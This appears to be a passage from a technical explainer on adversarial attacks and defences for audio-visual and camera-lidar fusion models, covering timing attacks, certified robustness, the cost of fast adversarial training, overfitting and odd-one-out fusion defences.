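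$$L(\delta^*) - L(\hat\delta) \ \le\ \lambda_1\big[\mathcal{L}_R(\delta^*) - \mathcal{L}_R(\hat\delta)\big] + \lambda_2\big[\mathcal{L}_M(\delta^*) - \mathcal{L}_M(\hat\delta)\big]$$

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the second term is at most $2\lambda_2$. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, MMA's part of the objective can make a difference of at most 0.2. The variance has no fixed upper limit, so TIA's part could make a larger difference. The size of the effect is unknown because Zhang and colleagues' weights are unknown.

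B may still be the better choice in practice. If PGD got stuck at a loss of 1.4 on this clip, training on an example with a loss of 1.7 would be an improvement. The extra terms can never raise the classification loss of the chosen example when the search is exact, but they might when it is inexact. A trainer could run both searches and keep whichever perturbation has the higher classification loss, which would take roughly twice the computation. Dropping the extra terms for the last few steps would take less, and the search would then finish by maximizing the classification loss alone.

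### Upper and lower bounds

Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising "the upper bound of the loss function". This is correct for an exact inner maximisation, because the maximum is an upper bound on the loss over all permitted perturbations. But any real attack returns one particular perturbation, $\delta_{found}$, so

$$L(\delta_{found}) \ \le\ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\delta) \ \le\ U$$

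where $U$ is any value that the loss provably can't exceed. Training with PGD or TMA lowers the left-hand side, which is a lower bound on the worst case. That quantity could fall from 1.4 to 0.4 while the true maximum stays at 2.0. Lowering $U$ would be different, because the worst case can never be above it.

### Why success in transfer is not enough

Most of the evidence for TIA and MMA concerns how well attacks transfer to other models. Adversarial training doesn't require transfer, because it uses the gradients of the model being trained to search for the perturbation that most increases that model's current loss.

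Suppose PGD reaches a loss of 2.0 on the surrogate and an average of 0.6 on seven other models, while TMA reaches 1.7 and 1.5. TMA is much better at attacking the other models, but PGD gives the surrogate a harder example to train on.

A fair comparison would run TMA and PGD on the same adversarially trained model, with the same budgets, number of gradient computations and random starts. Zhang and colleagues attacked defended models with full access, but reported only TMA's results there. TMA's transfer results don't show that it beats strong PGD on such models, though it may well do so.

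### Changes that don't fit in the budget

An attacker can also disrupt the timing or agreement between sound and video by delaying the sound, swapping the soundtrack or dropping part of the clip. Any of these can change the input values by a large amount.

Take a pure tone with amplitude 1, $x_a(t) = \sin(2\pi f t)$, and delay it by half a period, $1/(2f)$. The result is

$$\sin(2\pi f t - \pi) = -\sin(2\pi f t)$$

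The difference between the two waves is $2\sin(2\pi f t)$, so some values change by 2, about 33 times the budget of 0.06 that Tian and Xu used. For a 440 Hz tone, the delay is only 1.1 milliseconds, about the time sound takes to travel 40 centimetres. More generally, a short delay $d$ changes the tone by up to $2\sin(\pi f d)$. At 11,025 samples per second, even a delay of one sample changes the 440 Hz tone by up to 0.25, about four times the budget.

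Raising $\epsilon_a$ to 2 would allow the half-period delay, but if the waveform lies between −1 and 1, it would also let the attacker replace the sound with any other sound. A delay of a millisecond can greatly change a waveform but would hardly change a spectrogram, since each column of the spectrogram covers a longer window.

Swapping the soundtrack changes almost every audio sample, even though both recordings are real and unaltered. An attacker can drop a segment by replacing it with silence and black frames, which exceeds the perturbation budgets, or by cutting it out, which shortens the clip and leaves $x + \delta$ undefined.

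The min-max objective can still handle such changes if the defender describes them directly. For delays of up to $D$, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{|d| \le D,\ \delta \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_v+\delta_v,\ \mathrm{shift}_d(x_a)+\delta_a;\ \theta),\ y\big)$$

The search can be exact if the attack changes only the delay. At Tian and Xu's sampling rate, a shift of up to 0.1 seconds in either direction allows 2,205 whole-sample delays, and a computer can try them all. Adding the small perturbations makes the search as hard as before. The defender also has to decide in advance which changes to include and whether the label $y$ is still correct after each one.

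### The DejaVu attack

The DejaVu attack shows how much damage an attacker can do by changing timing, without altering the sensor measurements. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) tested it on systems that combine a camera with lidar. Each sensor timestamps its measurements, and the car's software pairs an image with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest. An attacker who falsifies the timestamps can make the software pair a current image with an old scan. Both measurements are genuine, so a defence that looks for altered pixels or distances will not detect the attack.

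The researchers delayed each sensor by up to five frames. These results are for detecting and tracking cars with a one-frame delay. The detectors' scores are mean average precision, and the tracker's score falls with missed cars, false detections and confused identities. In all three rows, higher is better and 100 is perfect.

| Model | No delay | Camera late | Lidar late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
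| MVXNet (detector) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion (detector) | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT (tracker) | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

In the last column, both sensors are late by the same amount, so their data match but show where the cars used to be. The detectors do as badly or worse in this case, so much of the damage seems to come from old information rather than from a mismatch between the sensors. BEVFusion's scores are also almost identical for delays of one frame and five, which is odd if growing misalignment is the cause.

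The tracker is better evidence that disagreement between the sensors matters. It performs well when both sensors are late, but its score falls to 22.1 when only the camera is late by three frames. Delaying only the lidar does little harm.

In a driving simulator, replayed lidar scans made the car fail to detect an oncoming truck and collide with it. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, and Shahriar and colleagues did not test it on a physical car.

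They also built a detector that measures how similar the camera and lidar features are across three consecutive messages. For constant delays, it ranked an attacked sample as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time on one dataset and 99% on the other. For random delays, the figures were 92% and 88%. They warn that the detector may fail against adaptive attacks.

These numbers probably overstate the danger to an audio-visual classifier. A car detector must locate objects in real time, whereas a clip classifier gives one label to several seconds of video. If a dog's bark arrives a tenth of a second late, the correct label is still "barking dog". Timing should matter more in tasks such as identifying which of two people on screen is speaking.

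### Which label is correct?

Adversarial training needs a correct label for every attacked clip. A clip of a barking dog keeps its label after a small perturbation, because a person would still see and hear the same dog. If the attacker replaces the barking with a violin, the correct label is no longer clear.

Shahriar and colleagues give an example in which delayed lidar data shows a pedestrian who is no longer in the camera's view. Their model reports the pedestrian, which agrees with the lidar but not with the camera. Whether a pedestrian is on the road now settles which is right, but no such fact settles how to classify a dog video with violin music.

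If attacked clips keep their original labels, two identical clips can have different labels. Swapping the violin's sound into the dog clip can produce the same clip as swapping the dog's picture into the violin clip, but the first is labeled "dog barking" and the second "playing violin". If both occur equally often in training, a model minimizes its average loss on them by giving each label a probability of one half. That loss is $\ln 2$, and a larger model or a longer search wouldn't reduce it.

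The defender has to settle this by defining the task. The answer should follow the soundtrack if the task is to identify which object makes the sound, and the picture if it is to identify what the person on screen is doing. In Kinetics-Sounds, for example, a video of snow shovelling set to music still counts as snow shovelling. A model could also output both labels, or report that the sound and picture don't match.

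Dropping segments causes a milder form of the same problem. If a clip contains only one bark, the label "dog barking" may no longer be correct after the second containing the bark is dropped.

### What a certificate would add

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's answer, so a defender who had one wouldn't need to know whether TMA searches that set better than PGD. The bound behind CRMT is an example, but it covers only one kind of fusion layer. Other methods track the possible outputs layer by layer, and these don't scale to large networks.

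Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, use random sampling instead, which works with any classifier. Their attacker may change, add or delete a limited number of elements in each modality, and each changed element may take any value. They tested the method on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Each input has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio elements, which at that number must be individual sound samples. The method works as follows:

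1. Pick 5 image frames and 1,000 sound samples at random.
2. Ask the classifier for a label based on these alone.
3. Repeat this 100 times and output the most common label, A.
4. From the votes, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of label A over all possible draws, and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up, with 99.9% confidence.

The attack can affect only the draws that include an altered element. If the attacker changes $r_v$ of $n_v$ frames and $r_a$ of $n_a$ sound samples, and each draw takes $k_v$ and $k_a$ of them, the chance that a draw misses every change is

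$$h = \frac{\binom{n_v-r_v}{k_v}}{\binom{n_v}{k_v}} \cdot \frac{\binom{n_a-r_a}{k_a}}{\binom{n_a}{k_a}}$$

In the worst case, all the other draws switch from A to the runner-up. A then loses $1-h$ and the runner-up gains $1-h$, so the answer is safe if

$$p_A - p_B \ \ge\ 2(1-h)$$

(The full theorem has small rounding terms as well.)

With 8 changed elements in each modality, $h$ is $0.675 \times 0.904 \approx 0.61$, so the gap between the two probabilities must be at least 0.78. MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips. An older method, designed for one modality and adapted by pooling the elements of both modalities, certified none.

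With 10 changed elements in each modality, MMCert's figure falls to zero, partly because it uses only 100 votes. The required gap is now 0.93, but with eight emotions to choose from, even 100 unanimous votes prove a gap of only about 0.83, so no clip could pass, however good the classifier. 1,000 unanimous votes would prove a gap of 0.98, which is enough. But with draws of this size, no number of votes could certify more than 11 changes in each modality, because $h$ falls below one half beyond that.

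The set of changes MMCert covers is also very different from the one used in adversarial training. PGD, TIA and MMA can change every frame and every sound sample by a small amount, so MMCert's guarantee doesn't cover them. It does cover an attacker who replaces 8 whole frames with pictures of a violin, which the usual budgets forbid. Eight frames are 7% of the video, but eight sound samples are only 0.01% of the audio.

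MMCert is stronger against additions and deletions. It certified more than 40% of clips against 10 additions per modality and more than 60% against 10 deletions per modality. A delay could count as silence added at the start, but 10 samples last less than a millisecond at 11,025 samples per second.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

Randomized smoothing is a related method that suits small changes to every number. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_a$ on the sound and $\sigma_v$ on the picture, and the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A > 1/2$ under that noise, the label is safe whenever

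$$\sqrt{\frac{\|\delta_a\|_2^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\|\delta_v\|_2^2}{\sigma_v^2}} \ <\ \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This covers joint attacks, but only weak ones. Suppose the attacker changes only the sound, $\sigma_a$ is 0.25 and $p_A$ is 0.999. The certificate then allows an $\ell_2$ size of $0.25 \times 3.09 \approx 0.77$. Tian and Xu's budget permits changes with an $\ell_2$ size of about 15, which is 20 times too large. More noise would raise the limit, but it would also drown out the bark.

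The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that adding noise to the waveform and adding it to the features lead to different claims about robustness. A certificate for a spectrogram therefore doesn't automatically cover changes an attacker makes to the waveform.

Separate certificates for sound and picture would not be enough, since they don't cover joint attacks. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a single certificate for changes to both images and text. It tests the certificate on filters that look for unsafe combinations of the two, but not on sound.

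Some changes, like the delays above, alter every pixel a lot but are simple to describe. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera and lidar systems against a car ahead that turns or moves further away. It divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees. Neighbouring angles give similar inputs, so smoothing can cover the gaps between steps, and therefore the whole range.

Huang and colleagues certified that one fusion model, CLOCs, would place the car accurately in 53% of 62 simulated scenes with turns of up to 30 degrees either way. The figure was 0% for the camera-only model, the lidar-only model and a second fusion model, FocalsConv, so fusion alone doesn't provide the benefit. The proof assumes that the distortion within each small step is never larger than at its ends, which they checked by experiment. Because the car really turns, both sensors record the same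 change and the correct answer is clear. The certificate doesn't cover sensors that contradict each other.

Multimodal language models such as VideoLLaMA2 are further from being certified. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification is best suited to individual parts such as encoders, and certifying the whole path from fused inputs to generated text remains difficult.

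## What does the training cost, and how has the cost been cut?

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measure the computation needed for adversarial training in passes through the network. Each pass runs the input forward and the gradients back. Ordinary training takes one pass per batch. PGD training with $K$ steps takes $K$ passes to find the perturbation and one more to update the parameters, so ten steps take about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

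On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report training times of 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training. That is 6.9 times as long, slightly less than the expected factor of eight. The attack passes may take less time because they don't need gradients for the parameters.

A second modality adds no passes if one backward pass computes the gradients for both sound and picture. If the attack updates the modalities in turn, as in VARMAT, each step needs two passes, and ten steps bring the total to 21.

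Video adds computation to every pass. Suppose a clip has 30 frames and the visual encoder handles each frame separately. Ordinary training takes 30 frame passes per clip, and ten-step PGD takes $10 \times 30 + 30 = 330$. With PGD, the soundtrack also goes through its encoder eleven times. Tian and Xu's model, which uses only one frame, would need 11 frame passes.

### Free adversarial training

A backward pass can give the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the input at the same time. PGD training uses only one of the two in each pass. Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both:

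1. Run a batch through the model with the current perturbation added.
2. Compute both gradients in one backward pass.
3. Update the parameters with one gradient. Move the perturbation by the full budget along the sign of the other, and clip it.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ turns, then move on to the next batch and keep the perturbation as its starting point.

With $m = 8$, 200 epochs (passes through the whole dataset) are replaced by 25 epochs in which each batch is used eight times, so the total work is the same as in ordinary training. Each perturbation is slightly out of date because its gradient is computed with the parameters from before the update.

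With $m = 8$ on CIFAR-10, the free method took 785 minutes to train a model that classified 46.8% of images correctly under twenty-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%. Clean accuracy was 86.0% for the free method and 87.3% for PGD training. With only two repeats ($m = 2$), the free method reached 33.9% under twenty-step PGD. Too many repeats lower clean accuracy, because the model sees the same few images many times in a row.

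When the perturbation is kept between batches, a change that fooled the model on a dog clip can become the starting point for a violin clip. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason to expect that starting point to be useful. They suspected that the benefit of keeping the perturbation came from starting with any nonzero perturbation.

### One step from a random start

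Wong and colleagues trained with one FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, training with a full-budget step from zero perturbation gave 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Starting the same step from a random point gave 44.0%, and starting it from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%. Lengthening the random-start step to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.1%, but lengthening it to 16/255 reduced it to 0%.

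The random start exposes the model to a wider range of changes. From zero, a full step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient up or down by exactly 8 levels, which is the limit, so the model never trains on smaller changes. If a pixel instead starts at $+3$, a step of 10 takes it to $-7$ or to 13, which is clipped to 8. A step of 16 takes it to $-13$ or 19, which are clipped to $-8$ and 8, so the model again trains only on the largest changes.

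Single-step training takes two passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the update. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD, using the same faster training techniques for all three:

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m = 8$ | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
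| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

The 80 epochs of free training count each repeat separately. The times per epoch match the pass counts almost exactly, but over the whole run single-step training is only 2.8 times as fast as PGD because it needs more epochs.

Wong and colleagues also compare their six-minute training time with the roughly 80 hours that earlier PGD training took. Most of that gain comes from a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the attack. Together, these changes cut PGD training itself to 17.5 minutes.

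In their own longer runs, seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best single-step model reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, so their description of the single-step method as equally effective is too generous. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they compared the single-step method only with free training. Both methods reached about 43% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255, but the single-step run took 12 hours instead of 52.

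### Catastrophic overfitting

The failures at 0% are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During training, the model's accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses, though the model still withstands the single-step attack used to train it.

Suppose the loss on the dog clip is 0.1 without a perturbation, 2.5 when every pixel moves by half the budget in some direction, and 0.2 when every pixel moves by the full budget in the same direction. A full FGSM step in that direction gives a loss of only 0.2, so training misses the perturbation that raises the loss to 2.5. PGD takes shorter steps and can stop at that perturbation.

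Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse by saving an image classifier every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed toward the perturbations that PGD found.

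A weak test can miss the collapse. As the model failed under ten-step PGD, its accuracy under a three-step attack with short steps rose to 86%. Pan found no statistic recorded once per epoch that reliably predicted the collapse, but more frequent measurements showed a warning period of 200 to 300 batches in which the two attack directions diverged.

The collapse is also hard to detect from the training loss. Pan interpolated linearly between the parameters of a robust version of the model and those of a collapsed one. The loss under the training attack changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by about three quarters. Ordinary training therefore has almost no gradient that would bring the parameters back.

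This explains why the model doesn't recover, but not fully why it starts to drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, comparing the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. It proposes repairs such as fine-tuning the affected parameters and penalising unusually large weights. Both explanations come from research on single-input classifiers, so neither shows how the collapse would unfold in a model with separate encoders for sound and pictures.

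A defender can watch for the collapse by running PGD on a few clips during training and stopping when accuracy on them drops. The computation this adds depends on how many clips are checked. An epoch of single-step training on Tian and Xu's 9,309 training clips takes about 18,600 clip passes. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 other clips would add at least 10,000 passes, but running it on 100 clips would add only about 1,000.

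### Robust overfitting

PGD training usually avoids catastrophic overfitting but has a more gradual problem called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point, more training keeps improving accuracy on attacked training images but lowers it on attacked test images. The model has adapted too closely to its training examples, rather than to one weak attack as in catastrophic overfitting.

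On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it, and they lowered the peak.

The best remedy was to keep the model from its best epoch. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training then matched TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness and had appeared much better. They chose the epoch using the test set, so the peak figures are slightly optimistic. Stopping soon after the peak also saves computation.

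Robust overfitting could be a serious problem for audio-visual models because their datasets are small. CIFAR-10 has about 50,000 training images, more than five times the number of clips in Tian and Xu's Kinetics-Sounds training set, though a clip contains much more data than a small photograph.

### Fast training by 2026

Many single-step methods have followed, each with its own way of preventing the collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and 100 epochs of training. They tested the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs:

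| Training | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, robust (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 117 | 19.8 | 476 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 116 | 17.0 | 476 |
| Free | 44.3 | 33 | 13.5 | 138 |
| Single step, random start | 43.1 | 32 | 16.3 | 135 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6 | 30 | 18.7 | 167 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 49 | 10.2 | 255 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 43 | 19.9 | 191 |

FGSM-RS-CS, NuAT and LIET all use single-step attacks. FGSM-RS-CS adds smoother convergence to the random start, NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes information about the label that would otherwise leak into training. LIET matches PGD with weight averaging on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time, and comes within half a point of it on CIFAR-10. (Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET.)

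Weight averaging uses a running average of the parameters from training as the final model. It improves PGD by six points on CIFAR-10 with almost no extra computation. Pan and Yao report using it for all methods, so the plain PGD row is presumably an exception. If a fast method beats only plain PGD, the averaging may explain the difference.

Some fast methods are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of random-start training had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, which suggests that the random start doesn't always prevent a collapse in longer training. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign, which penalises gradients that change direction near an image, took 599 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD.

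Pan uses the running average of the parameters to undo a collapse. If accuracy under PGD on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best, Pan's method replaces the current parameters with the average. After each batch, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current parameters, so a model that stays collapsed for 100 batches contributes only about 5% of the average. In Pan's experiments, the average therefore stayed robust while the current model failed.

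Combined with a new single-step method, the resets gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, level with PGD and weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the task, the combination gave 27.15% in about half the time of PGD, which gave 26.90%. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, but Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

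The method is sensitive to when it resets. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, when the average already included too many collapsed versions, and ended at 7.9% robust accuracy instead of 50.6%. The method also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the model. Pan calls the check free because the benchmark already runs PGD on validation images every epoch, but in other settings it would add computation.

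Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the closest tests on video, combining VARMAT with four single-step methods on data that includes video, sound and text. They attacked encoded features rather than raw frames, so their results don't show how much computation single-step training on whole clips takes, or how often it collapses.

Storage could also be a problem for single-step methods that start from the perturbation they found for the same example in the previous epoch. One of them, FGSM-PGI, used 18.6 GB of GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet in Pan and Yao's tests, compared with 4.6 GB for random-start training. A 30-frame perturbation at 224 by 224 pixels holds 4.5 million numbers, or 18 MB at four bytes each. Saving one for each of Tian and Xu's training clips would take about 170 GB.

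### One perturbation for several frames

Zhang and colleagues cut the cost by using the similarity of neighbouring frames. Their defence crafts each perturbation on a few moments and copies it to the others:

1. Divide the clip into short segments.
2. Pick some of the picture frames and moments of sound in each segment at random.
3. Make several transformed copies of each one.
4. Use TMA's combined objective to find a single perturbation per segment that works well on average over these copies.
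5. Add that perturbation to every frame in the segment, and likewise for the sound.
6. Train the model on the result.

The perturbation for a segment solves

$$\delta_v, \delta_a = \arg\max_{\hat\delta_v, \hat\delta_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x}_v, \hat{x}_a) \sim (x_v, x_a)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_v + \hat\delta_v,\ \hat{x}_a + \hat\delta_a,\ y)\big]$$

where $(\hat{x}_v, \hat{x}_a)$ are the sampled moments and $\mathcal{L}$ is TMA's objective. Zhang and colleagues base the idea partly on Kim and colleagues' finding that one repeating perturbation can fool video models across many clips.

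The actual saving depends on the number of copies. For a 30-frame clip and ten attack steps, the counts are:

| Training | Frame passes for the attack | For the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Single step on all frames | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Ten-step PGD on all frames | 10 × 30 = 300 | 30 | 330 |
| Ten steps on 10 sampled frames | 10 × 10 = 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Ten steps on 10 sampled frames, three copies each | 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 | 30 | 330 |

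Sampling a third of the frames reduces the total from 330 passes to 130, but using three copies of each sampled frame brings it back to 330. The same attack with three copies of every frame would take far more, at $10 \times 30 \times 3 + 30 = 930$ passes. The defence therefore makes training on TMA feasible, but it doesn't necessarily require less computation than ordinary PGD training. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many copies they used.

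A defender could also take fewer steps. Three-step PGD on all 30 frames takes 120 passes, slightly fewer than ten-step PGD on 10 frames. Zhang and colleagues compare their defence only with ten-step PGD, so it is unclear whether sampling frames works better than taking fewer steps.

Sharing a perturbation also makes the attack weaker. Consider one pixel position in three neighbouring frames, where the gradients of the loss are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3. If each frame has its own perturbation, the attack raises all three contributions, and to first order the loss grows by $1.6\,\epsilon_v$. A shared perturbation has to move the pixel the same way in each frame, so the loss grows by only $(0.8 + 0.5 - 0.3)\,\epsilon_v = 1.0\,\epsilon_v$. In general, for $n$ frames with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$,

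$$\epsilon_v\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big| \ \le\ \epsilon_v\sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|$$

and the two sides are equal only if no two gradients have opposite signs. Similar frames often have similar gradients, but a cut between scenes or a fast movement can change that. At test time, an attacker is free to perturb each frame differently, including in ways the model never met in training.

Copying a perturbation from one moment to the next is riskier for sound. If the model takes a waveform, the same perturbation can reinforce a vibration at one moment and partly cancel it a fraction of a millisecond later. A spectrogram changes more slowly, so its neighbouring columns are more likely to have similar gradients.

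Zhang and colleagues varied the share of frames they sampled. Sampling more frames improved robustness but took longer, and beyond a certain point the extra time brought little improvement. Sampling too few harmed the defence. This comparison is between versions of their own method, so it doesn't show how the method's training time compares with that of PGD or CRMT-AT.

### From easy to hard

The second part of the defence is a curriculum, in which training gets gradually harder. Three settings rise together: the share of frames sampled, the share of neurons in the fusion layer switched off at random (dropout), and the number of attack steps. They then return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats.

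The easy stages also need less computation. If the number of steps rises evenly from 2 to 10, the average is 6. With 10 sampled frames and no copies, training averages $6 \times 10 + 30 = 90$ frame passes per clip instead of 130.

Zhang and colleagues present the curriculum as a way to stop models from overfitting to particular attacks, and cite Rice and colleagues among others. But Rice and colleagues describe overfitting to the training examples, which is a different problem. Varying the attack could reduce catastrophic overfitting, while dropout is a common remedy for overfitting to the data. Zhang and colleagues don't test these effects separately.

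The comparison of schedules used one model, which processes the picture with ResNet and the sound with VGG, then adds their features. Compared with standard adversarial training, fixing both the frame sampling and the dropout at 20% improved the defence rate by 3.8 percentage points. Raising both linearly from 5% to 20% added another 0.8 points, and raising them along a cosine curve instead added 1.4. Most of the gain came from the sampling and dropout themselves, not from the order of easy and hard examples. Keeping both at 5%, or switching off 40% of the parameters without sampling frames, lowered the quality of the attacks used in training and reduced robustness.

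The 20% setting is ambiguous because Zhang and colleagues sometimes describe the ratio as the share of frames they use, and sometimes as the share they mask. Using 20% of a 30-frame clip means using 6 frames, which requires $10 \times 6 + 30 = 90$ passes, while masking 20% leaves 24 frames and requires 270. Their remark that a low sampling ratio produces poor attacks fits the first reading better.

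### How well the defence works

Zhang and colleagues tested their defence on the eight audio-visual models they had attacked earlier. They attacked each defended model using TMA, with full access to the model. They compared their defence with ten-step PGD training, CRMT-AT, mix-up and two other defences that don't train on attacks.

On Kinetics-Sounds, the three methods that use adversarial training beat the others by 10.9 percentage points. The new defence came first, beating CRMT-AT by 2.28 points on average. On MIT-MUSIC, it beat CRMT-AT by 2.2 points.

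The 10.9-point gap is good evidence for adversarial training, because two of the three methods in that group did not train on TMA. The narrower lead over CRMT-AT is less convincing. The Kinetics-Sounds test set is a tenth of the clips, so 2.28 points is about 35 clips per model. On MIT-MUSIC, 2.2 points is three videos per model. Zhang and colleagues don't mention repeating the training with different random seeds, and in Pan and Yao's image experiments some methods varied by several points between runs.

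The test also favours the new defence, because it uses TMA, the attack that defence trains on. The defence's lead could come from better training in general or just from training against that attack. PGD, or an attack that none of the defences had trained on, would make a fairer test.

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the defended models' accuracy on clean clips. The defence could lower it considerably, as adversarial training did for Mądry and colleagues' image networks. If the new defence lowers clean accuracy more than CRMT-AT does, a lead of 2.28 points under attack may not be worth the loss for a system that is rarely attacked.

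## Can the agreement of sound and picture serve as a defence?

An attack on only the picture or only the sound can make the two disagree, and this mismatch is a clue that someone has tampered with the clip. One defence uses it to find and ignore the input that disagrees with the others. Another flags clips in which speech and lip movements are out of sync. A third seems to do the opposite, by training the audio and visual features to be dissimilar.

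### Finding the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, give their model three inputs and assume that an attacker can change only one. (Yang here is Karren Yang, not the Zequn Yang who led the work on CRMT.)

They start from an ordinary model trained on clean data, freeze its encoders and add two parts. The odd-one-out network reads the features of all $k$ modalities and outputs $k+1$ probabilities: one for each modality being the perturbed one, and one for everything being clean. The new fusion layer holds $k+1$ small networks. Network $e_i$ combines the features of every modality except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. If $z$ stands for the features and $o(z)_i$ for the probabilities, the fused result is

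$$\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z)$$

Suppose the dog clip has sound, picture and a record of motion, and the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.90 that the picture is perturbed. The small network that leaves out the picture then gets 90% of the weight. The attacked picture still has some influence through the other three networks, which share the remaining 10%.

One training step goes as follows:

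1. Compute the features of a clean clip. Add up the classification loss and $-\log o(z)_{k+1}$, which is large if the odd-one-out network fails to recognise the clip as clean.
2. Attack modality $i$ alone, using the gradients of the whole defended model.
3. Compute the new features $z'$. Add the classification loss on the attacked clip and $-\log o(z')_i$ to the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other modalities.
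5. Update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layer to lower the total.

This method applies adversarial training only to the last part of the model. Yang, Lin and colleagues present it as needing less computation than training the whole model, but it updates 3.3% of the parameters on one dataset and 65% on another. The attacks also take about as much computation as before, because ten steps on each of three modalities require 30 single-encoder passes, roughly the same work as ten joint steps through all three encoders.

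They tested the method on three tasks. EPIC-Kitchens has 39,596 first-person cooking clips with frames, motion and sound, and the model names the action as a verb and a noun. KITTI is a driving dataset, where the inputs are a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from a pair of cameras. CMU-MOSI has film reviews as video, audio and text, and the model judges whether the speaker is positive or negative. These are the accuracies (%) for verbs on EPIC-Kitchens under ten-step PGD:

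| Model | Clean | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, ordinary training | 59.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 60.9 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| Odd-one-out | 61.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Model without the attacked input | – | 55.8 | 50.0 | 53.9 |

The last row shows what a defender could achieve by always knowing which input to ignore. The odd-one-out model comes within eight points of that result. Under attack, average precision for cars on KITTI rose from between 2 and 14 to between 85 and 90, but it fell three points on clean data.

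The odd-one-out network picked the attacked input in 94% to 98% of cases on KITTI and 73% to 89% on EPIC-Kitchens; guessing would give 25% on either. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the three KITTI inputs containing nearly the same information. On EPIC-Kitchens the network also wrongly flagged an input in a third of the clean clips. These errors didn't reduce classification accuracy on clean clips, presumably because two inputs are almost as good as three.

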